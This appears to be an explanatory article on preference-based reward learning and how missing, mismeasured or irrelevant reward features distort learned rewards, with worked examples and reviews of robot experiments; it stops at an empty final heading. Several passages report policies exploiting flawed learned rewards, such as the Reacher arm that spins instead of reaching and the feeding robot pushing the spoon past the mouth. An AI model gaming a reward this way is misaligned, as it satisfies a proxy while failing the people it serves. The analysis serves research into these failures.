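# How preference-trained agents behave when reward features are missing or wrong

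## Reward features, comparisons and two ways to learn from them

Preference-based learning is a group of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns what people want from comparisons. A person picks the better of two examples of behaviour, often hundreds of times, and an algorithm uses these choices to train the agent. Roboticists use such methods to teach robot arms and cars how to move. AI companies use them to train chatbots and call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

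Many of these methods, especially in robotics, describe behaviour through a short list of measurable properties, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The designer writes the list before anyone compares behaviours, and it may omit something people care about, include something they don't, or measure the right thing badly. A method can avoid the list by looking directly for behaviour that people prefer, but this may not help, because such a method makes assumptions of its own.

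Comparisons are useful because other kinds of feedback can be hard to give. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, point out that people find it hard to demonstrate a good motion on a robot arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard to say how many points a given movement deserves. Picking the better of two movements is quick. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, their paid raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The experiments with human raters needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

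### Policies, trajectories and reward features

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write it as a map from each state to probabilities over the available actions, so an agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run, from start to end. People compare trajectories, so they see only samples of what a policy does. With a chatbot, the written reply serves as the trajectory.

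A reward function gives each trajectory a number, higher for better. Often that number depends only on reward features, which are measurable properties of behaviour, and the list of features that the designer has assumed is the feature set. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used four for a simulated car on a three-lane road: how well it keeps to a lane, how close it stays to a target speed, how straight it points along the road, and how well it avoids the other car. Each feature has a value at every moment. Adding these values up over a trajectory $\tau$ gives a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

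$$R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + w_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

The designer chooses the features, and people's answers determine the weights $w$. A positive weight means people want more of the feature, a negative weight means they want less, and a weight of zero means they don't care. This linear form was the most common choice when *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field, and researchers still use it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, uses it for a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee, with features for the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays.

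A short list of features reduces the data needed to learn a reward, but nothing outside the list can affect that reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, imagine a person who shows a robot once how to carry a cup around a laptop. The person might want the cup kept away from the laptop, want it kept upright, or just like curved paths, and the one demonstration fits all three explanations. A robot that already has "distance to the laptop" as a feature can work out which is right with far less data.

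Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not remove this restriction. As Bobu and colleagues note, a finite feature set narrows the infinite range of possible reward functions, whatever kind of function combines the features. Even a network that takes raw images has inputs that somebody chose. The Atari reward models of Christiano and colleagues used no hand-made features, but their input was the last four observations, so an earlier event could affect the predicted reward only if it had left some trace in those four.

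The model class of a reward parametrisation is the set of reward functions it can express, and the same term applies to policies. With a linear reward, each choice of $w$ picks out one member of the class. A class is realisable if it contains the true reward and misspecified if it does not. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that carefully tracking uncertainty over $w$ does not protect against misspecification, because it only addresses which member of the class is correct and leaves out the possibility that none is. A policy class can also be misspecified, independently of the reward class, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) treats the two cases separately.

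### The Bradley-Terry model

Something has to connect rewards, which nobody observes, to the answers that people give. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(B) - R(A)\big)}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$. The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference in reward. The probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal, about 73% when $A$'s reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often the stronger one wins.

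Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. The model's predictions depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to every trajectory's reward would change no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale. With a linear reward, the difference is $w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))$. Any feature with the same value in both trajectories drops out, so comparing two equally fast runs gives the learner no information about the weight on speed.

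The choice of curve is a convention. The Thurstone model, which *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) presents alongside Bradley-Terry, uses the cumulative normal distribution (the probit version) instead of the logistic function. Both models make assumptions about how people answer, and those assumptions can be false even when the feature set is perfect.

### From comparisons to behaviour

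Two-stage learning first uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each behaviour a score. It then optimises a policy against that score with reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward. This is the usual form of RLHF for language models. In practice the stages can alternate, with people comparing new trajectories from the improving policy. A major advantage is that a fitted reward model can score any number of trajectories that nobody has watched. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Kaufmann and colleagues add that engineers can test the reward model by itself, before any policy depends on it. Wirth and colleagues note the risk that the policy inherits any errors in the reward model.

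Preference-based search looks for a good policy by comparing policies or their behaviour, without a feature-based score. One method that Wirth and colleagues describe keeps a pool of candidate policies. It runs two of them from the same starting state, shows a person one trajectory from each, and records which one they prefer. After enough rounds, the share of comparisons that one policy wins against another is an estimate of how likely people are to prefer it, and the algorithm breeds new candidates from the winners. This method takes a lot of human effort, because answers about one pair of policies do not carry over to the next pair. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 review, gives this inefficiency as the reason some methods estimate a score instead.

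 The sentence in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is blunt: learning a policy directly "can be highly sample-inefficient".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also does without a separate reward model, but it learns from a stored set of comparisons instead of trying out candidates. It trains a policy, usually a language model, with a supervised loss in which the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues report that for a long time hardly anyone had optimised policies directly from human feedback, and that the fine-tuning of language models revived the idea. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which presents a different direct method, gives part of the case for such methods,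 namely that people's answers are available to train on, whereas it is uncertain how faithfully a fitted reward reflects the original one. DPO drops the explicit feature list but keeps the Bradley-Terry model, and with it the assumption about how people answer.

### How a feature set can be wrong

A missing feature is a property that affects people's preferences but is not in the feature set. In the main example from Bobu and colleagues' 2020 paper, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. Features can also be missing because the task has changed. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has just arrived on a factory floor to help build chairs. The robot's features may not include a chair's orientation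 or how its legs attach. Sometimes the designer knows about the property but the learner has no access to it. According to *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), this kind of partial view is nearly inevitable in the real world.

A feature in the set can also be wrong. In the mildest case it is irrelevant, meaning that its true weight is zero. The coffee scene of Merker and colleagues, for example, contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen as distractors. An irrelevant feature does no harm if its fitted weight is also zero, but chance correlations in the teaching data can make that weight nonzero.

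Features can also be wrong because they are measured badly. The person reacts to what happened, while the learner computes its features from an estimate of what happened. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that cannot observe the true state and updates an estimate of it at each step, using an imperfect model of how the world behaves. Errors in the estimate can build up along the trajectory and pass into the features and the weights. The paper's bound on the error in the fitted reward has one term that shrinks as people answer more questions, one that depends on the accuracy of the world model, and one that comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the fit stable. Collecting more comparisons therefore does not fix a bad sensor or a bad state estimate.

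A feature can also have the wrong functional form, which Katz and colleagues list among the main difficulties of choosing features. Their speed feature is $-(v-1)^2$, where $v$ is the car's speed. It is highest at the target speed of 1 and falls on either side. If they had used $v$ itself, a positive weight would mean that faster is always better and a negative weight that slower is always better, so no weight could express a preference for the target speed. The model class would be misspecified even though the designer had picked a relevant quantity and measured it exactly.

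Merker and colleagues also identify a problem they call underspecification. The feature set includes a relevant feature, but the person paid little attention to it while teaching, so the data are a poor guide to its weight. Well-chosen questions can provide the better data needed, but questions alone cannot make up for a missing feature if the feature set stays fixed.

### Noise in people's answers

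All of these errors are in the learner's description of behaviour, whereas noise is error in the person's answers. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, define noise as the probability that a person's recorded choice is the reverse of their true preference. In the simplest case, that probability is the same for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some error, mostly on close calls. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance of a random answer, because people occasionally slip even when one clip is far better. Random slips tend to average out as answers accumulate, but the error from a missing feature does not, because the person may have answered every question correctly.

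A missing feature and random error in a person's choices can be hard to tell apart in a real data set. For example, a person might compare two pairs of runs by a coffee-carrying robot, with the same two speeds in each pair. The person picks the faster run in one pair and the slower run in the other, where the faster one left coffee on the floor. For a reward model whose only feature is speed, these are opposite answers to the same comparison, and they can't be distinguished from random choices. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 method for detecting misspecification can fail similarly. When the available features explain a person's input fairly well, the method can mistake the unexplained part for slight noise.

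People make more mistakes when two trajectories look alike or when the detail that matters is barely visible, and large swings in a robot's joint forces can make a good motion look unstable. Li and colleagues call these mistakes feature-dependent noise. Because they follow a pattern, a learner may fit the pattern as if it were a preference. In tests on simulated control tasks, a leading method for filtering out random label errors did significantly worse under some kinds of patterned noise, and methods with no explicit filter beat it in most settings. The claim that noise averages out is therefore safe only for noise unrelated to the behaviour shown.

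### A robot with a full cup

For example, a robot carries a full cup across a room. People care about its speed $s$ and the spill risk $t$, and their true reward is $s - 2t$, so one extra unit of spill risk cancels out two units of speed. The designer's feature set contains only $s$, so spill risk is a missing feature. This omission is the only fault, because the speed readings are exact and the true reward is linear. The robot has four possible behaviours, and each stands for both a single trajectory and the policy that always produces it.

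| Behaviour | Speed $s$ (in the feature set) | Spill risk $t$ (missing) | True reward $s - 2t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: walks slowly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: walks briskly | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| C: rushes | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| D: stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People use both columns when they compare these behaviours. A linear reward model over the designer's feature set has the form $w \cdot s$, with a single weight $w$ to fit.

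## How a missing or wrong feature distorts the learned reward

Suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C equally often, and give so many answers that the recorded shares match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. Any error in the fitted weight then comes from the missing feature, not from sampling. The speed-only model predicts that people prefer the faster behaviour with probability $\sigma(wd)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is the difference in speed. The weight that makes the answers most probable is $w \approx -0.80$.

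| Comparison | Speed difference $d$ | Share of people who prefer the faster one | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 1 | 64.6% | 30.9% |
| C against A | 2 | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| C against B | 1 | 6.9% | 30.9% |

The fitted rewards are about −0.80 for A, −1.61 for B and −2.41 for C. The model ranks A above B, although B is the best of the three and people preferred it to A almost two-thirds of the time. The model has to make the same prediction for the first and last rows because the speed difference is 1 in both. But people's answers in those rows go in opposite directions, and their dislike of C is much stronger than their preference for B over A.

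The weight of −0.80 comes from a first-order condition. The likelihood of the answers peaks where its slope with respect to $w$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} d\,\big(p - \sigma(wd)\big) = 0$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the faster behaviour. Each term is a prediction error multiplied by a speed difference. At the fitted weight the three terms are about 0.336, −0.096 and −0.240, and they cancel. So the fit doesn't need to get any single comparison right. It only needs errors that balance.

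No choice of $w$ would have put B first, because a positive weight puts C first, a negative weight puts A first, and a zero weight makes all three equal.

### The closest match in the model class

Fitting a reward model to comparisons is the same calculation as estimating a binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Statisticians have studied for decades what happens to such models when they are wrong, and their results carry over. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, proved that the estimate still settles down as data accumulate, and he called the value it approaches the "least false" parameter. In the notation of comparisons, it is the $w$ that minimises

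$$\Delta(w) = \sum_i h_i \left[\, p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(w)} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i(w)} \right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the true probability for pair $i$, $q_i(w)$ is the model's prediction, and $h_i$ is pair $i$'s share of the data set. The quantity in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler distance, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, which is zero only when the two probabilities agree. As answers accumulate, the fitted weights approach the least false ones, which may differ from the true ones. Hjort notes that a Bayesian estimate converges to the same weights whatever the prior, and that the argument also holds for probit models.

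Because of the shares $h_i$, the result depends on which comparisons were collected. In Hjort's illustration, two laboratories study the same phenomenon but sample it differently, so they publish estimates of different values. In the cup example, the fitted weight changes from about −0.80 to about +0.80 if people compare D, A and B instead of A, B and C, even though the people, the feature set and the true reward stay the same.

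The fit to D, A and B also looks good, with predictions within five percentage points of the true probabilities on all three pairs. Spill risk hardly changes among slow behaviours, so speed explains nearly all of the differences in their reward. But the same weight gives C a reward of about 2.4, the highest of the four, when its true reward is the lowest. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes this effect for ordinary regression, where a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs. High accuracy on comparisons between similar behaviours is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on dissimilar ones.

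The mix of questions affects the learned weight even when the behaviours stay the same. If people compare A with B nine times as often as they compare either with C, the weight rises from −0.80 to about +0.03, and C moves from last place to first. A learner that picks its own questions changes this mix as it learns. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a language model answers in place of people and its preferences differ from theirs. The choice of pairs changes how much those differences count along each feature, so it can change the fitted reward. The error there comes from the judge, while the error in the cup example comes from the feature set, but both upset the balance in the first-order condition.

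*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression parameter as well specified if it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. For reward learning, this suggests fitting the weights on two differently chosen sets of comparisons and checking whether they agree. A difference larger than sampling error is a sign of misspecification. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model is well specified, as the algebra of a missing feature shows.

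### One missing feature in the probit model

The probit version of the comparison model gives an exact answer. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the differences between two trajectories in two features, and let a person prefer the first trajectory whenever

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance 1. The feature set contains only the first feature. In the behaviours that people compare, the two are related by

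$$x_2 = \rho x_1 + u$$

where $u$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and is independent of $x_1$ and of the noise. The number $\rho$ is a slope: it gives the average change in the missing feature when the included one changes by 1. Substituting for $x_2$, the person prefers the first trajectory whenever

$$(w_1 + \rho w_2)\,x_1 + (w_2u + \varepsilon) > 0$$

The second bracket is a sum of two independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with variance $1 + w_2^2\tau^2$. A probit model assumes noise with variance 1. Dividing everything by the standard deviation puts the inequality in that form without changing anybody's choice, and the fitted weight is what then multiplies $x_1$:

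$$\hat w_1 = \frac{w_1 + \rho w_2}{\sqrt{1 + w_2^2\tau^2}}$$

The numerator contains a bias from the correlation between $x_1$ and the missing feature. When faster behaviours also tend to spill more, the weight on speed includes part of people's dislike of spills. The denominator shrinks the weight towards zero, even when $\rho = 0$, because the part of the missing feature that $x_1$ cannot predict looks like extra noise in people's answers, and noisier answers imply a smaller weight.

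Take $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -2$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The numerator is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the fitted weight is about −0.28. The learned reward therefore penalises speed, even though people like it. With $\rho = 0$ the weight would have been 0.71, which has the right sign but is too small. In this example the sign reverses when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

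Shrinkage is much less harmful than the other effect. Wooldridge, in *Binary Response Models*, derives it for probit with an unrelated missing variable and concludes that it is "not really" a problem, because the shrunken weights still have the right directions and relative sizes. If the missing feature is unrelated to all the included features, the remaining weights all shrink by the same factor, so the reward model ranks trajectories just as the true weights on those features would. The smaller scale does matter if something else, such as a fixed penalty, is later added to the reward. Wooldridge warns that the effect is much different when the missing variable is correlated with the included ones.

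The formula is only approximate for the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, because the sum of a normal variable and logistic noise is not logistic. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, measured the discrepancy in simulations. He generated 3,000 choices from two unrelated variables with equal weights, dropped one variable, refitted the model, and repeated this 100 times. The remaining weight fell to 0.665 of its full value on average, compared with the formula's prediction of about 0.70. When the dropped variable had two equally likely values, the ratio was about 0.61. These departures are modest, and the average effect of the remaining variable on the choice probability hardly changed.

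The formula also accounts for the cup example. Across the three pairs among A, B and C, the best-fitting slope of spill risk on speed is exactly 1, so the numerator is $1 - 2 = -1$. The variance in spill risk that speed doesn't explain is about 0.43. With the logistic noise variance of about 3.29 in place of the probit variance of 1, the formula predicts a weight of −0.81, and the direct fit gives −0.80. Among D, A and B, the slope is only 0.1 and the predicted weight is +0.80. Three pairs are far from a normal distribution, so agreement this close is partly luck, but the change in sign follows from the change in slope.

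The two effects can also cancel each other. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, wrote for sociologists who add a variable to a logit model and read the change in the other coefficients as a measure of confounding, their word for the bias through correlation. They show that part of the change is only rescaling, which sometimes offsets the confounding. With $\rho = -0.21$ in the worked case, the numerator rises to 1.42 and the denominator is still 1.41, so the fitted weight on speed is 1.00, equal to people's true weight. An engineer who then added spill risk to the feature set would see no change in the weight on speed, and might wrongly conclude that the two features were unrelated.

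In the normal case, the missing feature can't be detected from people's answers. Given $x_1$ alone, their choices follow a probit curve exactly, so the one-feature model predicts them as well as any model of $x_1$ could. Refitting on pairs with larger or smaller speed differences would give the same weight, as long as $\rho$ and $\tau$ stayed the same. The weight changes only when the relation between the features changes, for example when a new policy moves fast without spilling. Agreement between two sets of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that no feature is missing if both sets came from the same kind of behaviour.

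### Features measured badly

When a feature is badly measured, the true quantity is the missing feature in the formula, and the measurement is included in its place. The measurement has a true weight of zero because nobody cares about it for its own sake.

For example, suppose people care equally about two unrelated features, with a true weight of 1 on each, and that the differences in each have variance 1. The sensor for one of them adds independent normal error, also of variance 1. A measured difference of 2 then corresponds, on average, to a true difference of 1, so the slope is 0.5, and the unexplained variance is 0.5. The fitted weights are $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$ on the accurate feature and $0.5/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.41$ on the noisy one, a factor of two apart. Discounting the noisy reading makes sense while the sensor stays the same, but if an engineer later installed a better sensor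 and kept the weights, the robot would undervalue that feature.

Errors that build up over time are harder to analyse. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that uses an imperfect world model to form a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that people's answers exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model when those features are computed from the correct beliefs. No feature is missing, so the only errors are in the learner's beliefs. They also assume that the true world model is in the class of models the learner considers and that the learned model is close to it.

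One further assumption keeps the errors from snowballing. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states that two different current states can lead to, and let $\kappa_\Phi$ be the same for observations. The theorem requires

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Roughly, the influence of past states has to fade quickly enough for old errors to fade too. The expected belief error at any time is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error that the faulty world model adds in one step, or twice that error when $\alpha = 0.5$. The condition is demanding. If observations identify the state almost perfectly, $\kappa_\Phi$ is near zero and $\kappa_P$ has to exceed 0.75. A robot arm that reliably goes where its motors send it has a $\kappa_P$ near zero, and the theorem does not cover it. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the assumption can be conservative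 in nearly deterministic settings, and errors there may well stay small without the guarantee.

The learner computes each feature as its average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so errors in the belief become errors in the features. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability is on the wrong states, and no feature vector is longer than $B$, the features at that step are off by at most $2B\epsilon$. Over $T$ steps and two trajectories, the feature difference for one comparison is off by at most $4TB\epsilon$. The learner then fits its weights to these distorted differences. Given a distorted difference, the average prediction error at the true weights is generally not zero, so the true weights no longer satisfy the first-order condition, as in the cup example.

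Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the resulting bound is

$$\text{error in the weights} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}} \;+\; \frac{TB\epsilon}{c\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; r\sqrt{\zeta}$$

for $k$ features, $N$ comparisons and true weights no larger than $r$ in overall size. The bound counts an error more heavily along directions in which the compared trajectories differ a lot. The constant $\zeta$ is the size of the stabilising adjustment, which Zolnouri and Cayci set roughly in proportion to the belief error $\epsilon$. The second and third terms then both scale with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving them takes beliefs that are four times as accurate.

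The constant $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, and it makes the bound loose for long trajectories. With $B = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, the factor $1/c$ is about 9.5 at $T = 10$ and nearly 500 million at $T = 100$. The bound's form is useful, but its numerical value is a poor guide to the size of the error to expect on a real robot.

A synthetic test in the same paper fits that pattern. Zolnouri and Cayci generated answers from correct features and fitted the weights on distorted ones, with average belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30 and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The resulting error fell with more comparisons, was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, and always stayed below the bound. The researchers distorted the features directly by a chosen amount instead of running a real belief update, so the test checks only the last step of the argument and doesn't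 show how large belief errors are in practice.

### Why extra features usually cost less than missing ones

Adding an irrelevant feature does not make the model class misspecified. If the feature set includes everything people care about, the true reward is still in the class, with a weight of zero on the extra feature. The least false weights are then the true ones, and the fitted weight on the extra feature tends to zero as answers accumulate. This holds even if the extra feature is correlated with relevant ones, as long as it is not an exact linear combination of them.

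Adding features requires more data. In Zolnouri and Cayci's bound, the statistical term depends on $k/N$, so going from four features to eight takes about twice as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Correlated features require even more, because few comparisons separate them. More data does not correct the error caused by a missing feature. In the worked probit case, a million answers would still put the weight at −0.28, only more precisely.

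This is a reason to include a feature when in doubt, though there are exceptions. Comparisons take people's time, so a designer may have only fifty answers. With so few, it may be better to leave out a feature that people barely care about, because the bias from omitting it can be smaller than the error from estimating one more weight. Omitting a feature also does little harm if it hardly varies among the behaviours the agent could produce.

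A more serious exception occurs when an irrelevant feature correlates with a missing one. Suppose the cup-carrying robot has a microphone, and the designer adds motor noise to the feature set. Nobody minds the noise, but jerky movements are loud and also spill coffee. With the earlier numbers ($w_2 = -2$, $\tau = 0.5$, and a slope of 0.7 when spill risk is regressed on motor noise at a given speed), the fitted weight on noise is $-1.4/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.99. More data will not remove this weight, because noise does predict what people choose in those comparisons.

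Adding a microphone to the inputs of a coffee-carrying robot's reward model improves the model's predictions as long as loud movements keep spilling coffee. If somebody pads the motors, the model will score the robot as if it had stopped spilling, even if it still spills. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* traces such correlations to a shared cause or to biases in how the data were collected, and finds that they can ruin the resulting behaviour. The same problem occurs in reward models for chatbots, which have no hand-written feature list. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model, trained on a public set of preference data, that learned to rely on surface cues in the replies. Those cues did predict which reply was chosen in that data, so relying on them would have improved the model's score on an accuracy test that used more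 data of the same kind.

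## Experiments on reward models with missing, hidden or extra features

The probit formula describes a reward with a few weights. Many reward models are neural networks with dozens of inputs, and researchers study these by experiment. They define a true reward function and use it, instead of a person, to answer comparisons. They then add or remove features, fit a reward model to the answers, and compare it with the true reward.

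These experiments commonly measure the result in three ways. Preference accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. True reward is what the finished policy scores under the original reward function, and task success is how often the policy completes the task. A reward model can have excellent preference accuracy and still produce a policy that almost never succeeds.

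### A feeding robot that cannot see the food

The usual reference point is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, in which Jeremy Tien and colleagues trained several simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person pieces of food from a spoon. The true reward depends on how close the spoon is to the mouth, how much food ends up in the mouth or on the floor, how large the arm's actions are, and how comfortable the person is.

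Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on this reward. They then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave trajectories that ranged from skilled to useless. The largest data set compared every pair of 324 trajectories, 52,326 pairs in total, and the trajectory with the higher true reward was always the preferred one. The researchers fitted a neural network to these comparisons and trained a new policy for a million steps with the network's output as the reward.

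To test hidden features, they took away inputs that the true reward depends on, including the amount of food in the mouth or on the floor:

| Reward that the policy trained on | Relevant features | True reward | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | All visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned from comparisons | Some hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward | Some hidden | 128.9 | 99.0% |

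The two policies trained with hidden features differed only in their reward. Neither received information about the food while moving the spoon. The true reward still counted the food, so every spill lowered the score, and the robot learned a motion that kept food on the spoon without that information. The learned reward had no input for the food, so it could not penalize spills.

This result is relevant to direct search because a person comparing two feeding attempts can see a spill even when the robot's features don't capture it. But it doesn't show that comparisons alone would teach a robot to feed someone. The successful policy received the true reward at every step, which provides far more information than a choice between two whole trajectories. Tien and colleagues didn't train any policy directly on comparisons.

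The 97.3% also comes with a caveat, because a reward model with full information on the same task led to only 60% success and a true reward of −27 in the paper's main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A larger network is the likely reason, because one of the paper's measures has exactly the same value for the 97.3% run as for a run with a bigger reward network. Even 60% is far above the 4% success with the food hidden, so hiding the food has a large effect whichever run is the baseline. Too little data can be just as damaging, since success was 5.7% with full information but only 780 comparisons. It rose to 44% with 7,140 comparisons and to 60% with 52,326.

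Tien and colleagues computed saliency maps to find out what the reward model had learned instead. These maps show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly at each moment. Without the hidden features, the model put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action, none of which affects the true reward. It also put more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect it. The robot trained with this model brought the spoon close to the mouth but didn't keep the food on it. This fits the probit formula, in which features that vary with a missing one take on part of its weight.

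The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent over a chosen set of states. On the trajectories used for reward learning, the distance was 0.165 with full information and 0.684 with hidden features. The reward learned with hidden features was therefore already less accurate before any policy was trained on it, but an engineer without access to the true reward could not have computed this distance.

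### Irrelevant inputs

A policy can fail even when the reward model has every feature it needs. Tien and colleagues showed this in Reacher, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. Their reward model, trained on 52,326 comparisons, predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly. But the policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Instead, it folded its arm and spun. The learned reward scored this behaviour 45.0 and the better policy 3.4, so the fault lay in the learned reward, not in the policy's training.

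The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the torque the arm uses. The reward model also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed of each joint. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of them left in.

The saliency maps explain the spinning. In the training data, high joint speed went together with high reward slightly more often than not, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affects a comparison between two ordinary reaching movements. But a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in the training data, and its speed multiplied by the weight can outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

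Extra features did much more harm here than the theory of linear rewards suggests, where the weight on an irrelevant feature tends to zero. In Reacher, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%, and the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The theory is about the best fit to the behaviours that people compare, but a neural network can match the true reward closely on those behaviours and still give almost any score to speeds that no comparison covers.

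Removing the irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the model misused a relevant one. Most of the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. On that side, the signed distance to the mouth (positive on one side, negative on the other) ranks movements in the same order as the absolute distance. The model learned to reward the signed distance, so the reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. The network could have represented the absolute distance, but the training comparisons did little to distinguish it from the signed distance.

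The true reward is easier to learn in some tasks. For a simulated running robot rewarded almost entirely for forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on 7,140 or more comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the reward, since the one feature that mattered was among the model's inputs.

### Missing and extra outcomes for users of assistive devices

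Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested missing and extra features in a setting where comparisons are slow to collect. They work on assistive devices such as exoskeletons, and their features are outcomes for the wearer, for example how much energy walking takes. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes a controller setting will produce for a given person, so the wearer has to try each setting. Park and Collins allow two minutes per trial.

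The experiment used 30 simulated users. For each user, one randomly drawn function mapped controller settings to outcomes and another mapped outcomes to reward. Both functions were smooth and nonlinear. Users compared each new setting with the previous one. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, they picked the worse setting 24% of the time when the two rewards differed by 0.02, and 0.23% of the time when they differed by 0.08. The measure was preference error, the share of new comparisons that the reward model got wrong.

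In the tests of the feature set, which used ten outcomes, leaving out outcomes that users cared about increased the error sharply, while adding ones they did not care about increased it modestly. Park and Collins suggest that missing outcomes limit what the learner can identify at all, whereas extra ones make a fixed number of trials less efficient. They advise designers to keep any moderately plausible feature but not to add weakly motivated measurements.

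Less efficient learning can still take up a significant amount of the wearer's time. With eight outcomes and no feature errors, the best method of choosing questions needed about 413 trials to reduce the error to 10%, or nearly 14 hours of wearing the device. Random questions needed 958 trials. If an irrelevant outcome increased the 413 trials by a tenth, the wearer would need more than an extra hour.

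The modest harm from extra outcomes is compatible with the Reacher result because Park and Collins measured errors on new comparisons, not what a policy does when it seeks out extreme values of an irrelevant feature. Reacher's reward model would also have looked good by their measure. Their simulation also drew every outcome as an independent random function of the settings, so an extra outcome was unlikely to stand in for a relevant one. On a real wearer, many measurements rise and fall together. The independence probably also meant that missing outcomes mostly added unexplained noise, with little of the bias that comes from correlation. Park and Collins ran no human trials, so how much extra or missing outcomes matter in real users is unknown.

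### How much accuracy a missing feature costs

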